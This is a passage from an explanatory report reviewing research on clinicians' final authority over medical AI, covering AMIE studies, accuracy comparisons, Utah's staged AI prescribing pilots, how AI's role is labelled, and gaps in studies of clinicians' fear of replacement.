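The supervisors had final authority over AMIE's notes, but independent raters judged that their edits failed to improve diagnostic quality in 93.3% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. Their edits helped somewhat more often when people had written the notes. The supervisors had overseen colleagues before, but the study didn't replicate existing clinical practice, and Vedadi and colleagues say it probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Still, supervisors who learned of such results might find it hard to see giving final approval as using their expertise.

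AMIE has since talked to real patients, in a study that left much more to physicians. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care visit. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. The clinician assigned to the visit, who was not always the patient's regular one, received the transcript and a summary beforehand.

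Clinicians found the material useful for preparing. Raters who didn't know the source judged AMIE's diagnoses similar in quality to the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians' questionnaire covered preparedness, harm, trust and changes in behaviour, but not fear of replacement. The study had no comparison group.

In the Boston arrangement, the clinician still talked to the patient and worked out the diagnosis. In the earlier arrangement, AMIE did both and the physician approved the result. The physician formally made the decision in both, but only the Boston clinicians kept the tasks that physicians in Ghent had called the core of their profession.

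### How much automation clinicians want depends on the task

The Boston result suggests that clinicians may welcome a lot of automation in one part of the job and very little in another. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote examined this for intensive care in *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (2025). Bienefeld observed 30 shifts in six intensive care units, with about 559 nurses and physicians at work, and interviewed 12 senior staff. The team then considered how each job would change at the level of automation that 19 data science experts and 61 nurses and physicians had judged best in an earlier study.

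| Task | Preferred level | What Bienefeld and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | Nurses could leave the bedside without missing a critical event |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | Possible loss of autonomy for physicians, possible gain for nurses |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | Less administrative work, more freedom over when and where to do it |
| Diagnosing, and prescribing medication or treatment | 2 (partial automation) | Physicians keep their autonomy and the challenge of solving problems |

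The low level of automation for diagnosis and prescribing is consistent with clinicians' demand to make the final decision. At level 2, the AI makes suggestions, and the physician needs expert knowledge to confirm or reject them. One head physician said the "detective work" of diagnosis was what made the profession so rewarding.

The possible loss of autonomy comes from software analysing the medical data. This analysis shapes what physicians know before they decide anything, so leaving the diagnosis to them doesn't fully protect their autonomy.

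Nurses, by contrast, usually need a physician's approval before giving medication, so a system that reduces physicians' control could give nurses more. A head of nurse education wished that nurses at the bedside could "check with an AI or something right there in the moment" and then act. Allowing this would give nurses, who are also clinicians, more authority, but some physicians would experience it as a loss of control over other professionals. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), a study of staff in cardiac care, likewise found that acceptance of AI depended on the person's role and the context.

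These are predictions, since Bienefeld and colleagues studied the units without the AI and reasoned about what it would change. The preferred levels also combine the views of clinicians with those of data scientists, who won't have to work under them.

### When the last word costs accuracy

Leaving the final decision to clinicians protects patients from the AI's mistakes only if clinicians with AI outperform the AI alone. Most studies report only whether clinicians with AI outperform clinicians without it, which is a much easier test.

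*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applied both tests to two published datasets in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI. The data contain 8,723 reads, each a single clinician's judgment of one case, across six settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

Khosravi and Huo scored each judgement with a formula based on the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

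score = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability of disease, and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. Suppose a mole is a melanoma. A dermatologist who puts the chance at 60% scores 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and the AI's estimate of 90% scores 0.99. After seeing the AI's estimate, the dermatologist moves to 80% and scores 0.96, a gain of 0.12 points. Adopting the AI's estimate would have gained 0.15.

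The average results for melanoma follow this pattern closely. With AI support, clinicians scored 0.0836 higher than they did alone and 0.0206 lower than the AI. The gap between the AI and unaided clinicians was therefore 0.0836 + 0.0206 = 0.1042, and AI support closed about 80% of it. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for all six settings.

| Setting | Reads | Clinician with AI, compared with clinician alone | Clinician with AI, compared with AI alone | Share of the AI's lead captured |
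|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 | 68% |

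Explanations didn't help the clinicians judge melanoma. They trailed the AI by more with explanations (a gap about three standard errors from zero) than without (just under two), although that difference may be due to chance. The data come from a 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, which reported in its title that explanations enhance trust and confidence, so trust can evidently rise without accuracy improving.

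On these cases, AI made clinicians more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. A hospital that compared only clinicians with and without AI would miss that second result. The evidence is limited because these were reader studies that didn't affect anyone's treatment, and some clinicians judged the same case more than once. The score may also penalise doctors who are good at deciding what to do but unused to stating probabilities.

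Even if the AI is better on average, the clinician may be better in a minority of cases. Selective deferral is an attempt to find those cases. If it succeeds, the best arrangement may be to divide decisions between the clinician and the AI.

An earlier experiment helps explain why clinicians lose part of the AI's advantage. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the two as separate evidence, although both came largely from the same image. The paper concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, most cases should go to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

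Radiologists do use their final say to overrule AI in ordinary practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and found that radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI detected in its first year. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male ones to reject a detection, so how often an AI finding was kept depended partly on who read the scan.

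### The argument for AI alone

The most prominent case against always giving clinicians the final decision is the August 2026 *JAMA* article by Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla and a fourth author. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they considered five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guidelines and managing chronic disease. They think AI alone will probably soon do all five better than physicians or physicians who control an AI, and they expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030.

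The case for letting AI decide more rests partly on studies of AI alone and partly on studies of physicians supervising it. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. A review of 106 experiments found that working together improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. On real patient cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians who used it.

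That last gap may reflect how physicians used GPT-4 as much as supervision itself. When Everett and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4 to work as a collaborator, physicians using it did about as well as it did alone.

Two of the four authors have commercial interests in the conclusion. One is chief executive of a company that runs AI clinics, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI. That is a reason to check how they chose their evidence, and epocrates found a weakness in their choices. The four authors dismiss a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but much of their own evidence also comes from models that have since been replaced. Most of their evidence comes from written cases and simulations, which leave out the difficulty of getting information from a real patient. Newer models may well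 do better than the ones in these studies, but better results on the same kinds of tests would still leave out that difficulty.

They make an exception for radiology, where they think people and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The chest X-ray results in Khosravi and Huo's analysis suggest otherwise. Radiologists disagree about this too. In a debate reported in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Jha argued that autonomous AI would bring radiologists "different work" rather than less work. His opponent, Warren Gefter, a retired head of chest radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, said that current AI was not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough.

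John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied to the *JAMA* article that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, and that human judgement and intuition matter alongside accurate diagnosis and treatment, eMarketer reports. He doesn't dispute the accuracy figures, but claims that a doctor's job would survive even if AI did each of the five tasks better. This offers worried physicians a different reassurance from keeping the final decision, since it depends on what the job contains rather than who signs off. It will persuade only physicians who see the rest of the job as the important part, and many of those in Ghent saw diagnosis and therapy as the core of their work.

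In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol propose a middle course for radiology, in which clinicians and AI have separate roles instead of working on the same task. The AI could start, for example by gathering the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist would then interpret the scan. Alternatively, the radiologist could interpret the scan first and leave the report to the AI. Or the department could divide the cases, with AI handling some, radiologists handling others, and the two sharing the rest.

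Separating the roles would take the final decision away from clinicians in some cases and make it more meaningful in others. A radiologist would no longer sign off on thousands of normal scans that the AI had already read correctly, and would read the difficult ones without an AI answer. Whether radiologists would feel safer in their jobs is unknown. They would have clearly defined work of their own, but everyone could see its limits, and the hospital could change those limits with each new version of the software.

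### Utah reduces physician review in stages

Utah has begun to let AI prescribe. In the first pilot, which *The Clinician's Veto* describes, an AI agent from Doctronic processes prescription renewals for chronic conditions, limited to a list of 192 drugs. A second pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further by letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

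According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), human oversight of the acne system loosens as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after the fact. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

A physician approves prescriptions in advance only for the first 100 patients. The physician reviews the 300th patient's prescription later, when the patient may already be using the cream, and may never review the 2,000th patient's. The patients, drugs and software may be much the same after the 100th patient as before. The approval stage therefore works as a test that the AI has to pass, and each prescription the physician approves without changes is evidence that the approval is unnecessary.

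This gives supervising physicians a reason to doubt any open-ended promise that they will have the final say. A promise with a stated end is more honest, but a physician in the first stage knows that the job of approving prescriptions will end after 100 patients.

Few of the prescribers surveyed in *The Clinician's Veto* would have welcomed either pilot. Only 23.5% supported letting AI refill low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off for patients without complex conditions, and 14% supported it for those with complex conditions. Support for letting AI write new prescriptions on its own was 5% or less, even for low-risk drugs. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and people with strong objections may have been more likely to answer.

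Some objections had little to do with authority or jobs. One prescriber said that refill requests show clinicians how often a patient is seen and when the next follow-up is due. If an AI renews the prescription, the clinician has one less routine decision to make but may miss that the patient hasn't been in for a year.

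## How the AI's role is described: tool, second opinion or teammate

In Utah's acne pilot, the state changes what the physician does at each stage. A hospital can instead keep everyone's work the same and change only what it calls the software.

A ward doctor could see the same sepsis alert at the same moment, with the same right to ignore it, whether the hospital had introduced the software as a tool, an assistant or a new member of the team. Framing changes only that description, while workflow design determines who does what, such as whether the doctor judges the case before seeing the alert or has to sign a plan afterwards. Framing is much easier to change, since a hospital can reword its training slides in an afternoon. If wording alone made clinicians feel less replaceable, a hospital could reassure them without giving them any more control.

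Some labels also describe a workflow. A "second opinion" should come after the doctor's own assessment, so doctors will quickly notice if a hospital uses that name for an alert that arrives first.

### What the common labels imply

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Its *Augmented intelligence in medicine* explains that the term focuses on AI's assistive role and on a design that "enhances human intelligence rather than replaces it". The AMA adopted the term with its first AI policy in June 2018. Its board had argued that the term suited health care better because it reflected the enhanced capabilities of human decision-making, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. At the time, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld spoke of combining AI with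 "an irreplaceable human clinician".

The message has changed little since. In September 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a list of five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians, which describes the doctor's role instead of the software's. *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (Medical Economics, 2026) presents these responsibilities as work that is safe from AI.

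A doctor can learn little about a particular product from the label "augmented intelligence." The AMA's own billing categories include autonomous AI, some of which starts treatment unless a physician contests it. Other labels are more specific, but each omits something a worried clinician would want to know.

| Label | What a clinician would probably take it to mean | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
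| Tool | I use it and answer for the result | Whether I may decline to use it |
| Assistant | It does supporting work and I decide | How much of the reasoning it has done before I start |
| Second opinion | I judge first and it comments | What happens to me if I reject its comment and I'm wrong |
| Teammate | It makes judgements of its own and we share the work | Who answers for a shared mistake, and whether it has taken a colleague's place |

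The effect of calling the AI a "teammate" is the hardest of the three to predict. The word sounds friendlier than "autonomous system", but it might also suggest that the AI, unlike a tool, counts towards the number of doctors a hospital needs. Everett and colleagues used "teammate" in the title of their trial, but no physicians in it used the same system under another name, so the trial can't show whether the word made a difference.

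### How colleagues judge a doctor who uses AI

How the AI's role is described can also affect how clinicians see one another. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians at two Johns Hopkins hospitals in Baltimore in August and September 2024 for *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*. The 276 who finished were 178 physicians, 28 residents and fellows, 60 physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and 10 people in other clinical roles. Another 123 started the survey but didn't finish.

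Each participant read one of three versions of a short case, chosen at random. In every version, a physician assesses the same patient with diabetes and recommends the same new drug to lower blood sugar. One version doesn't mention AI. In another, the physician uses generative AI, software that writes text on request, as the primary decision tool. In the third, the physician uses it as "an additional level of verification".

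| Average rating of the physician | No AI (90 raters) | AI as a check (93 raters) | AI as primary tool (93 raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1–7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence as a doctor (1–7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience provided (1–5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Every difference between the versions was statistically significant (P < .001). Physicians who used AI as the primary tool scored more than two points lower on skill and competence than physicians who used no AI. Describing the AI as a check roughly halved the gap on all three ratings, but the physician still scored about a point lower on skill and competence.

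The skill score averages answers to two questions, one about the physician's clinical management and one about whether the new drug was appropriate. The drug was the same whether or not AI had helped to choose it, but answers to the two questions were closely related (correlation 0.86), so participants probably thought the drug was less appropriate when AI had been involved.

These clinicians saw some value in AI itself. On average, they rated its usefulness for making an assessment accurate at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and gave 4.96 to a version customised for Johns Hopkins. They gave similar answers whichever case they had read. Yang and colleagues suggest one explanation, that observers credit a good decision to the software and so give the doctor less credit, but the experiment didn't test this.

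In all three versions, the physician made the recommendation and nobody overruled it. A clinician can therefore make the final decision and still lose standing with colleagues. Similarly, the Italian radiologists worried more about their authority than their decisions. Losing standing can also mean less work for a doctor. Yang and colleagues point out that patients often can't judge a doctor's quality and rely on referrals from other clinicians, whose opinions depend partly on reputation.

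This makes one kind of professional identity threat look like a reasonable prediction, since a doctor who agrees that AI may lower physicians' professional status could be right about how colleagues will react. However, participants were judging an invented physician, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone felt threatened or whether real referrals change.

It is unclear whether the wording or the workflow reduced the penalty. Yang and colleagues call the verification version a framing, but readers may have pictured a doctor who had made a plan before opening the software. If that way of working reduced the penalty, a hospital couldn't get the same benefit by renaming software that its doctors consult first.

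The physician in the comparison group also had no help of any kind, and no version showed a physician checking a guideline or phoning a diabetes specialist. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who asked for advice seemed less competent even when the advice improved their decisions, so part of the penalty may apply to any visible help. Choosing a diabetes drug is also routine, and colleagues might be more forgiving in a rare case.

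The participants were volunteers from one health system, and their attitudes may already be out of date. More than 80% of American physicians now use AI in their work, about twice the share in 2023, according to the AMA. Doctors who use AI themselves may be less likely to look down on others who use it.

### Changing only the name of the adviser

A cleaner test of a label keeps the advice identical and changes only its stated source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues did this in their 2021 experiment, *Do as AI say*, with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, recruited through hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short history and a piece of advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but it was labeled as coming from an AI system in half the design and from an experienced radiologist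 in the other half. Six of the eight pieces of advice were accurate.

Radiologists rated the quality of the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from AI (P = .001). The other physicians' ratings did not reliably differ. The label did not reliably affect how many diagnoses either group got right. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time.

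The radiologists rated the AI's advice lower but followed it just as much. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what the radiologists thought. Either way, a hospital that gave its software a more acceptable name might get better survey ratings from its doctors without changing how they use it.

The radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice didn't reappear in a study two years later. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, repeated the task using only accurate advice and analysed answers from 222 physicians. In the abstract, they report that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the difference in the detailed results was almost zero (0.03 points on a 7-point scale, P = .77). Radiologists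 were 0.32 points more confident in their own diagnoses when they believed the advice came from AI.

Radiologists may have warmed to AI between the two experiments, or they may have reacted differently because none of the advice was wrong. The 2023 analysis found that physicians who believed more strongly in professional autonomy didn't rate the advice reliably lower, but it didn't test whether they reacted differently to the AI label.

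More recent evidence again favours the human adviser. *Why Clinicians Still Trust Humans Over (Gen)AI Systems* (Spatscheck, Airich and Wirsing, 2026) attributed identical diagnostic advice to a human expert, a rule-based AI or a generative AI. In the preliminary results, clinicians rated the advice as more trustworthy and more competent when they thought it came from a person. They rated the two kinds of AI much the same, and stating the adviser's confidence made no difference. Clinicians seem to have reacted to the adviser being AI, with little regard for the type. Neither this experiment nor the two by Gaube and colleagues tested whether clinicians would respond better to "augmented intelligence".

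Studies that don't assign the label at random are harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing whether an expert or an AI had written it. They guessed the source about as well as chance, yet gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. The higher ratings could reflect prejudice against AI, or clinicians may have assumed that a person wrote the answers they liked.

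### How the public judges AI beside an expert

Some studies of the public come close to testing the hospital's promise that clinicians make the final decision, because participants are told that a human is involved. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice that supposedly came from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. They rated the human's advice as more reliable and more empathetic. Advice from a human with AI scored no better than advice from AI alone, and both scored a little under 0.3 standard deviations below the human's.

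Patients may think less of a doctor for even minor uses of AI. Medical Economics reports an experiment in which 1,276 American adults saw mock advertisements for a family physician. Participants whose advertisement mentioned AI rated the physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even when the physician used AI only for administrative work.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable reaction when they varied the AI's role. Their 166 participants, recruited online, imagined being patients and watched a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. In one version, the technician checked two points of the scan against a reference book. In another, the technician asked an AI to check them. In the third, the AI monitored the whole scan and gave input without being asked. The technician made two errors in half of the videos and none in the others, but always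 finished with a good scan. The AI was always right.

Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 on average when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 4.61 when the technician used the book. The first rating was reliably higher than the other two, which didn't differ reliably from each other. Errors lowered opinions of the technician even when the AI caught them, but had no reliable effect on trust in the AI.

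These raters were not clinicians, and the expert was a technician whose scan would go to someone else for diagnosis, so the ratings are weak evidence of what physicians think of a physician who uses AI. Still, the comparison with the reference book shows that asking an AI for help doesn't have to look worse than consulting another source. Yang and colleagues didn't compare AI with another source.

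### The missing experiment on clinicians' fear

No published study appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to see the same system described as an assistant, a teammate or a replacement, and then measured how threatened they felt. The studies by Ackerhans and by Moldt and colleagues measured identity threat, but neither varied what the AI was called.

The closest experiment comes from office work. Emma Wiles and colleagues, with researchers at Boston Consulting Group, recruited more than 1,200 human resources and finance managers. Fortune (2026) reports that they all reviewed the same document, which contained several errors. One group believed it came from a human employee, another from an AI tool, and a third from a named AI "employee".

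Wiles and her colleagues found that managers whose organisations had already put AI on the organisation chart caught 16% fewer errors when the draft was labelled as the work of an AI employee rather than an AI tool. These managers also asked for an additional review 44% more often and put more of the responsibility on the AI. The label had little effect on other managers.

According to MIT IDE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy, treating AI agents as employees eroded professional identity and trust and didn't increase adoption. The business website Rework, citing the consultants' article in *Harvard Business Review*, reports that fear of being replaced rose by about 7% and trust fell by about 10%.

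This is the best available evidence that wording alone can change how much people feel AI is replacing them, since everyone reviewed the same document. The experiment shows that a label can make people more afraid than the word "tool" does, but not that "assistant" or "augmented intelligence" would make them less afraid. Managers reviewing a document also differ from doctors, who have a licence, a specialty and legal responsibility for a patient. If the result does apply to medicine, doctors at a hospital that listed its sepsis software as a member of the ward team might feel less secure and miss more of the software's mistakes.

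Some psychologists expect "teammate" to cause similar problems. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the organisational psychologist Harris-Watson warns that the term could make workers feel devalued by their organisation and less committed to it. Her recent work suggests that the term may also make people less willing to work with AI agents.

Descriptions of AI may feel threatening mainly because of the independence they imply. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 2,702 members of the public, in which describing an AI as autonomous raised their sense of threat more than describing it as sentient, meaning able to feel. If clinicians react in the same way, "it only advises" should be among the most calming things a hospital can tell them. But that stops being true once the hospital lets the software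 close low-risk cases or renew prescriptions without a doctor, and the staff who used to do that work will be the first to notice.

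## What studies of human-AI teaming have measured

The experiment on clinicians' fear is missing even though there is plenty of research on medical AI. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, from January 2022 to September 2025, or more than three a day. But researchers who study clinicians and AI working together mostly measure how well the pair performs, and sometimes how much the clinicians trust the AI.

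### Accuracy comes first

In the broadest count, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), Strong, Rogers and colleagues screened 17,463 records and kept 140 studies, from January 2015 to October 2025, in which people and AI both contributed to a healthcare task. Their scoping review maps the research without combining the results into one estimate. Eighty-eight of the studies were about diagnostic interpretation, such as reading a scan. Another 26 covered treatment decisions, 20 screening and triage, and 11 documentation and administration, with some studies in more than one group.

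Researchers probably study diagnosis so often partly because it is easy to score. They can have the same radiologists read a set of old X-rays with and without AI, then compare their readings with the known diagnoses. Among the 73 diagnostic studies with numerical outcomes, the main measure was accuracy in 39, sensitivity (the share of sick patients the reader identifies) in 12, and time or efficiency in 9. The other 13 used agreement between readers or a statistic for how well a reader separates sick patients from healthy ones.

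Even the performance data are incomplete in many studies. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. Researchers need that result to tell whether giving clinicians the final decision reduces accuracy. Only 4 of the 26 treatment studies evaluated the AI by patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths in hospital.

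Strong and colleagues don't report how many studies measured autonomy, professional identity or job security. The outcomes they list as examples include diagnostic performance, time, errors, cost, usability, workload and acceptance. Some of the 140 studies could also have asked clinicians whether they felt threatened, since the totals wouldn't show this. Strong and colleagues do describe "role erosion" as plausible but under-studied, particularly when clinicians move from interpreting to checking.

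Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, examined the narrower question of what makes clinicians decide better or worse with AI. They included 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirty-three measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions, such as whether clinicians followed the AI's advice. Only five measured all three.

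The attitudes measured were trust (11 studies), confidence in the AI or in decisions made with it (8), views of the AI's usefulness or quality (7) and how well clinicians felt they understood it (4). Jackson and colleagues looked only for attitudes towards the system, so a study that measured only how clinicians felt about their own future wouldn't have qualified.

Reviews with a wider or different scope have a similar emphasis. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) examined 104 studies of human-AI teams in fields from aviation to gaming and found that performance was the most common subject, followed by trust. One of the 104 examined job satisfaction, competence and autonomy, but it was about supply chain management. *AI Adoption, Adaptation, and Workforce Sustainability in Medical Imaging* covers 69 articles, of which 41 identified perceived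 benefits as a reason for adopting AI and 28 centred on trust.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies. Ten peer-reviewed studies met its criteria. The abstract reports accuracy, scores, time and factual errors, but nothing about how clinicians felt.

The pooled results are also very uncertain. In the two studies that gave combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with a language model scored 4.88 percentage points higher than those without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). But the result of a similar new study would probably fall between about 32 points worse and 41 points better (the prediction interval). Across three studies, the models saved no time overall. Wang and colleagues searched only up to June 2025, so newer models may do better.

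### Trust as the main measure of feeling

These studies measure trust more often than any other feeling. Strong and colleagues found that 57 of the 140 studies they reviewed measured it explicitly. They sorted the methods into four groups, and some studies used methods from more than one.

| How researchers measured trust | Studies (of 57) | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 41 | Ratings of trust, confidence or willingness to use the AI |
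| Qualitative methods | 19 | Comments in interviews and focus groups |
| Behaviour | 17 | How often clinicians adopted the AI, overrode it or changed a decision |
| Calibration | 6 | Whether clinicians trusted the AI when it deserved trust |

The self-report group is loosely defined and includes both radiologists who feel more confident in a diagnosis and those who say the software is reliable. In 28 of the 57 studies, trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the AI rose, but Strong and colleagues warn against treating such increases as evidence that clinicians relied on the AI appropriately.

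The 57 studies of trust can't show whether clinicians felt secure, because trust can rise without clinicians feeling less threatened. In Ackerhans's experiment, explanations made participants trust the sepsis software more but left them about as threatened as before.

Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for "appropriate trust", which matches how accurate the AI is, instead of trying to raise trust. In three of the studies of explanations they reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, so more trust was worse for those patients.

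Fear of replacement can be accurate or inaccurate. A radiologist may correctly expect the hospital to need fewer readers. If a reassuring message then lowered that radiologist's fear score on a questionnaire, researchers might report a success even though the radiologist's view of the job had become less accurate. A full test would compare clinicians' fears with what their hospitals go on to do, as well as with other clinicians' fears.

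### What counts as a benefit

Strong and colleagues conclude that the benefits of AI (better performance, faster work and higher acceptance) are clearest when it helps with specific, limited steps and clinicians "keep responsibility for the final decision". This is little evidence about whether anyone feels less replaceable, though a hospital could easily quote it as proof that its promise to leave clinicians the final decision works.

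The review by Strong and colleagues does not test who should decide, because it excluded studies of fully autonomous AI and so has no group of clinicians who had lost the decision altogether. It contrasts the successful cases with poorly integrated software and frequent false alarms, which can add work even when the clinician has complete authority. Thirteen papers in the review held that the clinician remains responsible, but this was a position on accountability rather than an experimental result, and some of them justified it by the current limits of AI.

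Of the 140 studies, 121 (86%) reported positive findings on the outcomes they chose. Strong and colleagues caution that this figure isn't an estimate of how well the teams work. They didn't formally assess the studies for bias, and they think the evidence probably over-represents positive findings. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI could improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity, where the pair does better than either alone, was uncommon.

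A result can count as a benefit and still give clinicians a reason to worry. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians diagnosed complex written cases of kidney disease. Those with AI help had the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it. By the usual standard, this is a clear success for teamwork, but OpenAI's GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. A kidney specialist could be grateful for the help and still conclude that the AI doesn't need a clinician. Researchers also count faster work as a benefit, although it may let a hospital operate with fewer clinicians.

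### Where the evidence on threat is thin

The research on accuracy has mostly used qualified doctors. Forty-two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed recruited attending physicians, who have finished their training, and only one recruited medical students. By contrast, nearly all the participants in Ackerhans's experiment on threat were students. She chose them partly because they are future users who are still forming a professional identity.

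In the survey by Moldt and colleagues, students and clinicians expected similar practical benefits from AI, but students felt more threatened. Students may therefore be reasonable substitutes for physicians in measuring expected benefits, but not in measuring how threatened physicians feel. A change in the software might still raise or lower threat by the same amount in both groups, but the Ackerhans study included only eight physicians, too few to test this.

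Threat studies also rely heavily on invented software, including the sepsis system, the all-purpose Sherlock and the three AI systems in Moldt's cases. Accuracy studies often use invented AI too, and 12 of Jackson's 45 studies simulated the AI's advice, but this matters less there because a diagnosis is right or wrong whoever wrote the advice. A doctor's sense of threat may depend on things that a written case leaves out, such as what the head of department says after a doctor overrules the software, or whether the hospital replaces a colleague who retires.

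Most of these studies are also short. Ackerhans's participants took about 15 minutes on average to finish the survey. Only one of Jackson's 45 studies followed clinicians over time. It lasted two weeks, and their adherence to clinical guidelines rose throughout. A promise that clinicians will make the final decision is meant to hold for years, and a doctor who believes it at first may stop believing it after a few months of signing plans that the software wrote.

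*Exploring the role of professional identity* (Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 131 studies of how hospitals and clinics introduced decision support systems. Clinicians' views of the software's effect on their professional identity improved as implementation went on, but physicians' sense of threat stayed fairly constant. About half of the studies date from before 2017, so they provide little evidence about today's AI. The evidence of change over time also comes largely from comparing separate studies at different stages, rather than from following the same people.

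Few researchers study AI after a hospital has started to use it. Two of Jackson's 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 11 of the 140 in the Oxford review focused on implementation. Another exception, outside these counts, is *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, which followed a single tool as a radiology department introduced it. Beforehand, a registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". Once it was in use, registrars complained of false positives and too much output, and one called it "too junior at the moment". A doctor who thinks that probably has little fear of being replaced by this version. An invented system that always works can't reassure doctors in this way, because they never see it make mistakes.

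The range of specialties and countries is also narrow. Of Jackson's 45 studies, 29 used images or video and 36 were about diagnosis. Ackerhans and Moldt both worked in Germany. More than half of Ackerhans's participants lived in Schleswig-Holstein or Hamburg, and the clinicians who read Moldt's cases all came from one teaching course in Tübingen. Fear of replacement probably depends on the local job market, so a result from a country short of radiologists may not apply where several candidates compete for each post. Both reviews also included only research in English.

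The largest gap in these experiments is that their threat scales barely cover losing a job. Physician autonomy is hard to measure because, as Grosser and colleagues found, it has no agreed definition. Fear of job loss is easier to measure, and an experimenter could add the AI Anxiety Scale's statements about job replacement to a threat questionnaire with little extra work.

When a study doesn't ask directly about replacement, researchers have to rely on what people happen to mention. In the interviews about trust in *From resistance to reliance*, 4 of 18 radiologists raised concerns about radiologists losing their jobs to AI. The other 14 may not have been worried, or the topic may not have come up.

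### How many clinicians a test would need

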